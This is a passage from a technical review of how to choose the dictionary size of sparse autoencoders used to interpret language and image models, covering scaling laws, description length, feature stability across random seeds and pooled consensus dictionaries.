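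On a simple enough task, the number of features can stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. It tested small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three logic puzzles of four bits each, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. The SAE dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the feature count levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested, and with a penalty of 10, the features disappeared. Whether the count levels off therefore depends on the penalty as well as the network, and in a language model nobody knows beforehand how many features to expect.

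### Compute budgets and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues treated dictionary size as a question of how to allocate compute. Training an SAE takes compute roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. For each amount of compute, they looked for the combination of the two that gave the lowest training loss. This lowest loss fell as a power law in compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to set the number of training steps for their SAE with 34 million features.

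This method gives the best dictionary size for a given budget, and that size always grows with the budget. It also treats training loss as a measure of quality. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect proxy and had little confidence that it was the best one. Many features in their largest SAE were dead, so a size chosen for its loss can still be wasteful.

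Their rule relates the number of live features to how frequent a concept must be to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. This gives a more meaningful target, because a researcher could decide how rare a concept the SAE should capture and then calculate how many live features it needs. Similarly, in Zito and Miller's method for mutational signatures, the analyst sets the smallest signature worth keeping instead of K. However, the rule for SAEs comes from a few kinds of concept in one model, and half of the concepts at the chosen frequency would still lack their own feature.

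A link between frequency and size could also explain the power law. In the model proposed by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an SAE divides its F features among the concepts so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = F

Here pᵢ is the frequency of concept i, nᵢ is the number of features devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that concept when it is present. If one feature captures a concept completely, the best solution gives one feature to each of the F most common concepts. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is also proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the concepts left out contribute a loss proportional to F^(−α). The curve has no elbow in this case because there are always more concepts, each a little rarer than the one before.

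### Concepts that curve

Some concepts vary continuously and don't fit a single direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such shapes feature manifolds, and found that an SAE can keep adding features to one without discovering anything new.

Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle. With more features, each can cover a shorter arc, and the SAE needs less total activation. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features had divided up the circle. For hollow spheres in more dimensions, the loss could keep falling until the SAE had at least 10,000 features.

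This becomes a problem if the SAE neglects rare concepts in order to cover common ones more finely. Suppose that the loss on each concept falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to F. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

F^((1+β)/(1+α))

Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. In one of their simulations, only the most common concept was curved, yet an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

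The loss falls as a power law whether the SAE is finding new concepts (F^(−α)) or mostly dividing up old ones (F^(−β)). A researcher therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve which of the two the extra features are doing.

Michaud and colleagues left open whether real SAEs have this problem. Their best evidence against it came from letting a concept's strength vary as well as its position, which is probably more realistic. The SAEs then stopped adding features at about two per dimension, one in each direction. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few features pointed in almost the same direction as another, whereas many would if large numbers of them covered the same small surface.

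The value of α is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues found that the firing rates of features in two published SAEs fall with rank to the powers 0.74 and 0.57. They took this to suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model the power is 1 + α, which must be greater than 1, so neither measurement fits it. They also note that splitting and absorption could make the firing rates of features differ from the frequencies of concepts.

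Later studies found that SAEs do break up curved concepts, though not always neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture of the two solutions, in which some features cover small regions while others overlap and duplicate one another. They conclude that low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the features recover the shape coherently. In tests on artificial shapes, the SAEs did best at an intermediate L0, so changing the dictionary size alone may not help.

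Curvature may also account for part of the floor. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces that differed in dimension and curvature. Among those with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, while curvature alone explained 9%. For the error left at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. An SAE builds each activation from a few straight directions, so on a curved surface a larger dictionary can keep improving the approximation without making it exact. Cai and colleagues' mixture models behave similarly when they approximate a non-Gaussian group with more and more Gaussians.

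### Counting the bits

If the error always favours a larger dictionary, one remedy is to charge for the dictionary's size. The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs by imagining that someone sends each activation as a list of active features and their strengths. The number of bits for each activation is at most about

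L0 × (B + log₂ F)

where B is the number of bits for one strength and log₂ F is the number needed to say which feature it belongs to. The decoder must be sent too, but only once, so its cost for each activation becomes negligible in a large dataset.

An SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each strength describes an activation in 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, although their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE gives the shortest description with either figure, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

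Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the description for each active feature. In the GPT-2 example, doubling shortens the description only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less at the same reconstruction error. The error has to stay the same because otherwise the shortest description would be the least accurate.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes that had the same error on test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries had features for small fragments of digits, and large ones had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset. An intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

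Description length can also separate useful splits from wasteful ones. Suppose that "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of activations. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can have three, for blue squares, other blue things and other squares. To compare the descriptions, add up the entropy of each feature, which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it is active:

| How often blue and square occur together | Two features | Three features |
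|---|---|---|
| 1% of activations, as expected by chance | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% of activations | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

A separate "blue square" feature is worth having only if blue squares are common enough. A sparsity limit would favour it in both cases.

Description length is less certain to give a practical answer for a large language model. By Gao and colleagues' formula, an SAE for GPT-4 with 1 million features and k = 50 leaves about 33% of the variance unexplained. An SAE with 16 million features can match this with k = 21. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the description shrinks from 1,350 bits to about 650. If the formula holds at these values, the best size by this criterion is at least as large as the largest SAE Gao and colleagues trained. These bit counts are upper bounds that treat all features as equally common, so a more exact calculation could change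 the result.

In 2026, researchers extended the method to curved concepts. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single features with blocks of b directions that switch on together, so that one block can hold a whole circle. They tested this on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Reconstruction improved as they increased the number of blocks, the number active at once or the size of each block, so it couldn't be used to choose among them. They therefore added up four costs:

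bits = log₂ C(G, k) + strengths + remaining error + dictionary / N

Here G is the number of blocks, C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. Grouping directions into blocks means fewer bits are needed to specify which are active. Choosing 10 blocks of three directions from 10,000 blocks takes about 111 bits, whereas choosing 30 directions separately from 30,000 takes about 338. But larger blocks require more strengths to be sent, and the total was lowest when b was between 2 and 4. When Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions, it used only about three on average.

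They used the total to choose the size of a block, and blocks beat single features at every dictionary size they tried. To calculate the total, they first had to decide how much error to accept. They made the activations gradually less precise and checked when simple classifiers began to fail. Identifying objects and outlining them still worked when the activations kept about 80% of their variance, but estimating depth needed about 90%.

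## Does stability across seeds point to a right dictionary size?

If there is one true dictionary, SAEs of the right size should agree across random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. On one MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them.

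This is evidence against a unique list of features that any SAE would find, but it doesn't show that 131,000 was the wrong dictionary size. To test that, we need to compare several sizes, as genomics researchers do with K. If there is a preferred size, runs with different seeds should agree more at that size than at others, or agree much less at larger sizes.

### How many features two SAEs share

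Two SAEs list their features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature in one SAE a different partner in the other and maximizes the total cosine similarity of the pairs. In the conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe doing this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. If they had compared only decoder vectors, they could have counted two features as shared that point the same way but respond to different inputs.

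Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. An earlier post from the same research group, EleutherAI, reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, using the same matching rule, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would.

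When Paulo and Belrose varied only the dictionary size on Pythia-160M, the overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew. EleutherAI also tried a looser rule, under which a feature passes if its encoder and decoder pairings agree, however dissimilar the partners are. More than 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 still failed. If the overlap falls steadily with size, the most stable dictionary is the smallest one tested. Kotliar and colleagues warned against making that choice for gene programs.

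Earlier SAEs had looked much more stable. In Leask and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 Small, 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a sparsity penalty, while most of their own used TopK. They found more overlap when they trained ReLU SAEs themselves.

Larger dictionaries were hard to test because pairing two dictionaries of 131,000 features already took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. The time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so pairing dictionaries twice as large would take about eight times as long.

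### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a cheaper test that gives every feature its own score. They train N + 1 SAEs with different seeds and pick one as the anchor. For each feature in the anchor, they look for the most similar decoder vector in each of the other N SAEs, and count a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The feature's reappearance probability is

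p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / N

They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. A stable feature therefore had a match in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs, and an unstable one in at most four. 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% fell in between. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs shared about 75% of their features on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia-160M, because the model, the part of the network, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differ.

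cNMF applies a similar test to its programs, but with a much stricter threshold. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.7 lie about 0.77 apart, while Kotliar and colleagues allowed an average distance of at most 0.10. Part of this difference is reasonable. Gene programs have no negative weights, so even unrelated programs tend to be more alike than unrelated SAE features.

Both SAE teams also kept the training data and its order the same across seeds, so they measured only the effect of the starting point, as Kotliar and colleagues did.

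Unlike a large K with the dispersion coefficient, a larger dictionary shouldn't make features look stable by chance, even though it offers more candidates for a match. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, far below the 0.7 required for a match. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this with SAEs of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserved the angles between its features but broke any correspondence with the other dictionary, and found that no feature had a match.

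### Three sizes compared

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 32,768 | Stable, 65,536 | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 32,768 | Unstable, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
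| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
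| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The stable share is highest at the smallest size in five rows, at the middle size in two and at the largest size in two. It rises with size at layer 4 of GPT-2 but falls at layer 10. Stability therefore doesn't always decline as the dictionary grows, although Paulo and Belrose's results might suggest that it does. No single size gives the highest stable share at every layer, even within one model. When the share is highest at either end of the range, the best size by this criterion may lie outside it.

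Stability peaks at the middle size in only two layers of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, the unstable share jumps from 9.6% to 46.8% at the next size up, which looks like the drop in stability that Brunet and colleagues searched for. If the jump meant that the layer had run out of features, we might expect something similar at layer 4 of the same model, but there the stable share reaches its highest value. Gerasimov and colleagues don't give a cause. Layers may differ in how many features they hold, or the training may have gone wrong.

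A researcher could also choose the size with the smallest share of unstable features, but this would change the choice in five of the nine rows. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share halves as the dictionary grows, which favours the largest size, while the stable share falls from 65.3% to 58.8%, which favours the smallest. Both shares fall because the share of features in between rises from 30.5% to 39.1%.

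### Counting stable features

A lower share can still mean more stable features. Multiplying each share by the dictionary size gives these approximate counts for four of the layers:

| Model and layer | Stable features out of 16,384 | Out of 32,768 | Out of 65,536 | Gained per 100 added, first doubling | Gained per 100 added, second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 5,600 | 11,700 | 25,400 | 37 | 42 |
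| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 6,900 | 18,300 | 41,600 | 69 | 71 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 | 63 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 11,200 | 20,600 | 33,400 | 58 | 39 |

At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary has the highest share of stable features, but the largest has three times as many of them. Doubling the dictionary raises the number of stable features as long as their share falls by less than half, which held for every doubling at all nine layers. The largest dictionary, with 65,536 features, therefore always has the most stable features, even at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the last doubling added about 2,100 stable features and 27,500 unstable ones.

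Kairov and colleagues also found that the stable components persisted in larger decompositions while the average stability fell. Someone who wants as many reproducible features as possible, and can ignore the rest, has good reason to prefer the number of stable features to the share of features that are stable. The share matters more to someone who has to trust a feature without checking it in other runs.

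One compromise is to keep doubling the dictionary only while each doubling yields enough stable features, such as at least 50 for every 100 features added. With that threshold, we would use 16,384 features at layer 4 of GPT-2, 32,768 at layer 7 of Pythia-160M and layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, and 65,536 at layer 4 of Pythia-160M. If we required only 30, we would use 65,536 at all of these layers except layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The rule is workable, but it mostly replaces choosing a dictionary size with choosing how many unstable features to tolerate.

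The count also gives every stable feature equal weight. Some may just be combinations of simpler concepts, such as "blue square", so a rising count doesn't guarantee that the larger dictionaries contain new concepts.

### How reliable are the percentages?

Gerasimov and colleagues let several features in one SAE match the same feature in another, so two near-duplicates can both count as stable. This would favour large dictionaries if they contain more near-duplicates. But in a check against one-to-one pairing, 97.8% of the features that matched under either rule matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the rules, and Lim and colleagues found few near-duplicates in their own SAEs.

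Duplicates can still be a problem with other training methods, and pairing features one to one doesn't help when every run makes copies of the same features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired features this way when they tested a version of their method that had no safeguard against duplicates. On an image model, removing features that closely resembled one another shrank the dictionary by 41% and lowered the average similarity between seeds from 0.85 to 0.78.

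A threshold of 0.7 could also match features that mean different things. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features fire. For features that matched in every seed, the median correlation between their activations was 0.90, while for the second-best match the median was no more than 0.03. So most of these matches seem to be the same feature. A high correlation doesn't rule out faults that every run shares, such as a "starts with S" feature that always misses "short".

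The comparison between dictionary sizes is uncertain because the reported stable share varies even at a single size. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report a stable share of 44.7% when comparing dictionary sizes and 52.2% when comparing SAE types at k = 64. The unstable shares are 8.0% and 9.8%, respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the 7.5-point difference in the stable share, which is five times as large as the change between the smallest and largest dictionaries at this layer.

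A different number of seeds could explain it. Suppose a feature has a true probability of 0.97 of reappearing. With 95 comparisons, the rule allows four misses, and the feature counts as stable 84% of the time. With 19 comparisons, a single miss brings it below 95%, so it counts as stable only 56% of the time. The rule for unstable features also becomes stricter with fewer comparisons. If so, the sizes can still be compared as long as each had the same number of seeds, but small differences between them mean little.

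### SAE type and L0

Changing the kind of SAE affects stability far more at this layer than changing the dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
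| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

A hierarchical TopK SAE learns one dictionary that has to work at several values of k. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero. At an L0 of about 60, replacing TopK with a ReLU SAE raised the stable share by 29 percentage points but worsened reconstruction. Quadrupling the dictionary size at this layer lowered the stable share by 1.5 points. A dictionary size can therefore be called the most stable only for a particular way of training.

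Within TopK SAEs, stability falls as k rises. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern on Pythia-70M, where the stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. They used three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other seeds. This is a weaker test, since a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.7 passes it about half the time. At k = 256, only 21% of the features fired often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable. Features that rarely or never fire get little training, so there is little reason to expect them to match. If a larger dictionary has more dead features, its stable share can fall for this reason alone.

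Choosing L0 by stability would lead us to low values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features mix correlated concepts at low L0. If each run mixes the same concepts, the features will be stable but wrong. The same concern applies when we compare dictionary sizes at a fixed k, since one dictionary could look more stable only because k suits it less well.

### Training length and data

Stability also depends on how long the SAE trains. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly, then levelled off near 8%, so longer training doesn't remove the disagreement between seeds. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, after leaving out features with a match in only one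 of the two other SAEs.

Stability is hard to compare fairly across dictionary sizes. With the same number of tokens and the same k, each feature in a dictionary of 65,536 is active a quarter as often, on average, as one in a dictionary of 16,384. The larger dictionary may therefore look less stable because its features have had less training. Too little training also caused the false elbow in Koriagin and colleagues' reconstruction results.

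Reconstruction error isn't a good guide to whether an SAE has trained for long enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. These are the shares of features that matched the reference for Gemma 2 2B:

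| Tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a form of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch, so L0 can vary between tokens. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference. Their average score was 0.007 lower, on a scale where 1 means that using the reconstructions does not harm the predictions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well enough to seem fully trained while most of its features would still change a lot with more data.

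The size of the gap depends on the matching threshold. For BatchTopK SAEs on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, 73% of features matched after 50 million tokens at a threshold of 0.3, but only 18% did at 0.7. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens from different seeds probably wouldn't match completely either, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole gap.

Stability therefore depends on the amount of data, as it did for Alexandrov and colleagues' mutational signatures. In principle, SAE researchers could train dictionaries of each size until the share of stable features stopped changing before comparing them. This would take a lot of compute, because each size needs several seeds and larger dictionaries need longer training.

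Lim and colleagues offer a way to estimate stability with less compute. They trained a classifier that uses six statistics from a single SAE to predict whether a feature is stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but much less well when they fitted it to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to SAEs trained on 1 billion. Their dictionaries always had 16 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, so it isn't clear that the classifier could compare dictionaries of different relative sizes.

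### A control with a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, a control similar to shuffled data in genomics. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. SAE training alone therefore doesn't produce the stable features found in the trained GPT-2.

The difference was less clear in the scores for automatic descriptions of the features. A language model describes a feature from examples of text on which it fires, and the description is scored by how well a language model can use it to predict whether the feature fires on other text. Many features from the random network still scored well. Choosing a dictionary size by these scores could therefore favour features that don't reappear in other runs.

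The control is more useful for rejecting a dictionary than for choosing between dictionaries. If SAEs of other sizes trained on a random network also have so few stable features, nearly every size in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison would pass a test like Gandolfi and Tramontano's, probably including the largest dictionary at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### When the size is right but the runs disagree

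Low stability would be a clear warning about size if SAEs of the right size always agreed. Choi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 768 dimensions and combined about 60 features, and each SAE had exactly as many features as the true dictionary. They compared TopK SAEs with their own method, ConSDL, which optimises the feature strengths separately for each activation, much as NMF does for each cell. When all features were equally common, the average cosine similarities between matched features were:

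| True number of features | TopK and true features | TopK, between seeds | ConSDL and true features | ConSDL, between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The TopK SAEs had the right size in every row, but their agreement between seeds fell from nearly perfect to very low. ConSDL recovered the same dictionaries almost exactly, so the data contained enough information to recover them, but the TopK SAEs did not. If we had judged the third row by stability, we would have concluded that 9,216 features were too many.

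Choi and colleagues found a similar difference between methods on real models. They trained dictionaries with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features at three levels of L0. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between seeds over all nine combinations was 0.73 for TopK and 0.84 for ConSDL. Similarity also varied more across the combinations for TopK (standard deviation 0.13) than for ConSDL (0.05).

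As the dictionaries grew, the number of features with an average similarity above 0.7 rose more slowly or levelled off for most types of SAE, particularly on image models. It kept rising for ConSDL. On CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, ConSDL found about 9,000 such features in its largest dictionary, while a ReLU SAE of the same size found about 4,000. A researcher who had tested only the ReLU SAE might have mistaken its limit for a property of CLIP.

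In the simulations, higher agreement between seeds tended to come with more accurate features, with a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings. One exception was a type of SAE that selects its features one at a time. With 3,072 features, some much more common than others, it reached a similarity of 0.60 between seeds but only 0.25 with the true features.

Because the learned and true dictionaries always had the same size, these simulations don't show whether stability peaks at the right size. To find out, researchers could keep the true dictionary at 6,144 features and train smaller and larger SAEs, as Kotliar and colleagues did when they varied K around 14. The smaller SAEs might be the most stable if different seeds merge the same concepts.

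## What are the unstable features, and should a consensus dictionary leave them out?

Consensus NMF discards programs that too few runs reproduce, because most of them are noise or faulty merges and splits of real programs. A similar filter would remove many features from an SAE. This would do little harm if those features were noise, but an unstable feature could also be a rare concept that only some runs find, or one of several equally good ways to describe something real.

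### What unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues examined the unstable features in their main experiment, the 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. These features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They also tend to respond to the spelling of words. When a language model wrote descriptions of the features, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words starting with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

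The contrast is greatest for features that almost never recur. Among features that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs, "substring" and "phrase" each appear in about 21% of descriptions. A filter set much above 5% would therefore remove many features that are not mainly about spelling.

To measure how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked some of them by setting their strengths to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total. Masking the unstable group still lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking the smaller stable group lowered it much more. The effects on GPT-2's predictions followed the same pattern. But these effects are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that fires on one token in 500 can have a small average effect even if it matters a lot on that token.

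### Why a subspace can recur when its features do not

The decoder vectors of unstable features also occupy a smaller part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of vectors, divided by the sum of all its singular values. If the vectors extend equally in m perpendicular directions, the effective rank is m. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

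The unstable features of different SAEs span similar subspaces, even though the individual features don't recur. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Two subspaces this large would overlap a lot by chance, but a linear classifier provides more specific evidence. When trained to recognise unstable features from one SAE's decoder vectors, it worked almost as well on another's, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes within the same region.

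They tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The features the SAEs learned in place of the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time and were poor matches for the true ones.

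The plane is a problem because an SAE receives only the sum of the active features, and many different pairs of features in the plane give the same sum. Three features at 120° to one another can reach every point in the plane with non-negative strengths, and they still can if all three are turned by the same angle. Two runs can therefore find the same plane but share none of the features in it. If one run's three features are turned by 60° relative to the other's, the highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5, too low to count as a match.

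Turning the axes probably doesn't fully explain the 25%, because two such sets of three directions in a plane, turned at random, would still match about 76% of the time at a threshold of 0.7. The SAE also has about 17 features that it doesn't need for the plane, and these may differ between runs. Turning the axes would have a much greater effect in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles.

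The true features in the plane can be partly recovered. When only one of them is active, subtracting the active features outside the plane from the activation isolates it. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which a single unstable SAE feature fired, added that feature's contribution to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own features did, but the researchers needed to know how many features the plane contained. Retraining the encoder around the recovered features did not improve explained variance, so lowering reconstruction error would not have led the SAE to them.

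### Curved concepts and imperfect training

Curved concepts could create the same ambiguity in a language model. An SAE can cover the circle for the days of the week with many different sets of features, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different, equally valid sets. They did not test this by comparing seeds, but they found that a curved concept can be understood only by looking at several features together. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, some features for years respond to the last digit, so they fire every ten years, while others respond to the decade.

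Features that cover different parts of one circle can point in very different directions, so a consensus method that groups features by direction, as cNMF groups programs, can separate features that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to sort nine features into their correct groups, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed, but measures of which features fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. The test was small, but it suggests that consensus methods should also compare when features fire.

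Other unstable features may result from poor training. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, ConSDL recovered dictionaries on which TopK SAEs disagreed, so the data did determine the features. On the image model CLIP, they grouped each dictionary's features into clusters by direction. ConSDL reproduced the clusters' sizes and centres more consistently across runs, and its advantage grew as the clusters became finer. Better training might therefore make some unstable features stable, but features in an ambiguous subspace may need to be treated as a group.

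### From consensus NMF to a pooled dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary by pooling features from many runs. They don't present it as a version of cNMF, but most of its steps have a counterpart there:

| Step | cNMF | Pooled SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Run NMF many times with the same K | Train up to 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each |
| Rescale | Scale programs to length 1 | Scale decoder vectors to length 1 |
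| Pool | List the programs from every run | List the features from every run, up to 1.6 million |
| Merge | Sort the programs into K clusters | Go through the list and drop any feature with a cosine of 0.7 or more to one already kept |
| Represent | Take the median of each cluster | Keep the first copy |
| Filter | Drop programs with too few close neighbours, before clustering | Keep the 16,384 features that recur most often, after merging |
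| Refit | Refit the usages, then the programs | Tune the new SAE on about 2 million tokens |

After tuning, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, which explains 0.892 of the variance at this size with k = 64. A dictionary built from the least recurrent features did worse than a new SAE trained from scratch on the same 2 million tokens. Even when the source pool had only four or ten runs, the selected features were mostly highly recurrent.

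Gerasimov and colleagues compared the pooled dictionary with an ordinary one on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a labelled concept from one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading association by switching off 20 features | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others by switching off 20 features | 0.107 | 0.090 |

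The pooled dictionary was slightly better on the tests of what features represent and slightly worse on the tests that switch features off. The last score fell by about a sixth. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Keeping the first copy of a feature is cruder than taking a median. Suppose copies from different runs deviate at random from a common direction, and any two have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. Each copy then has a cosine of √0.7, or about 0.84, with the common direction, while the average of many copies would be much closer to it. Averaging the decoder vectors would be an easy way to bring the method closer to cNMF, but the encoder would then need retraining.

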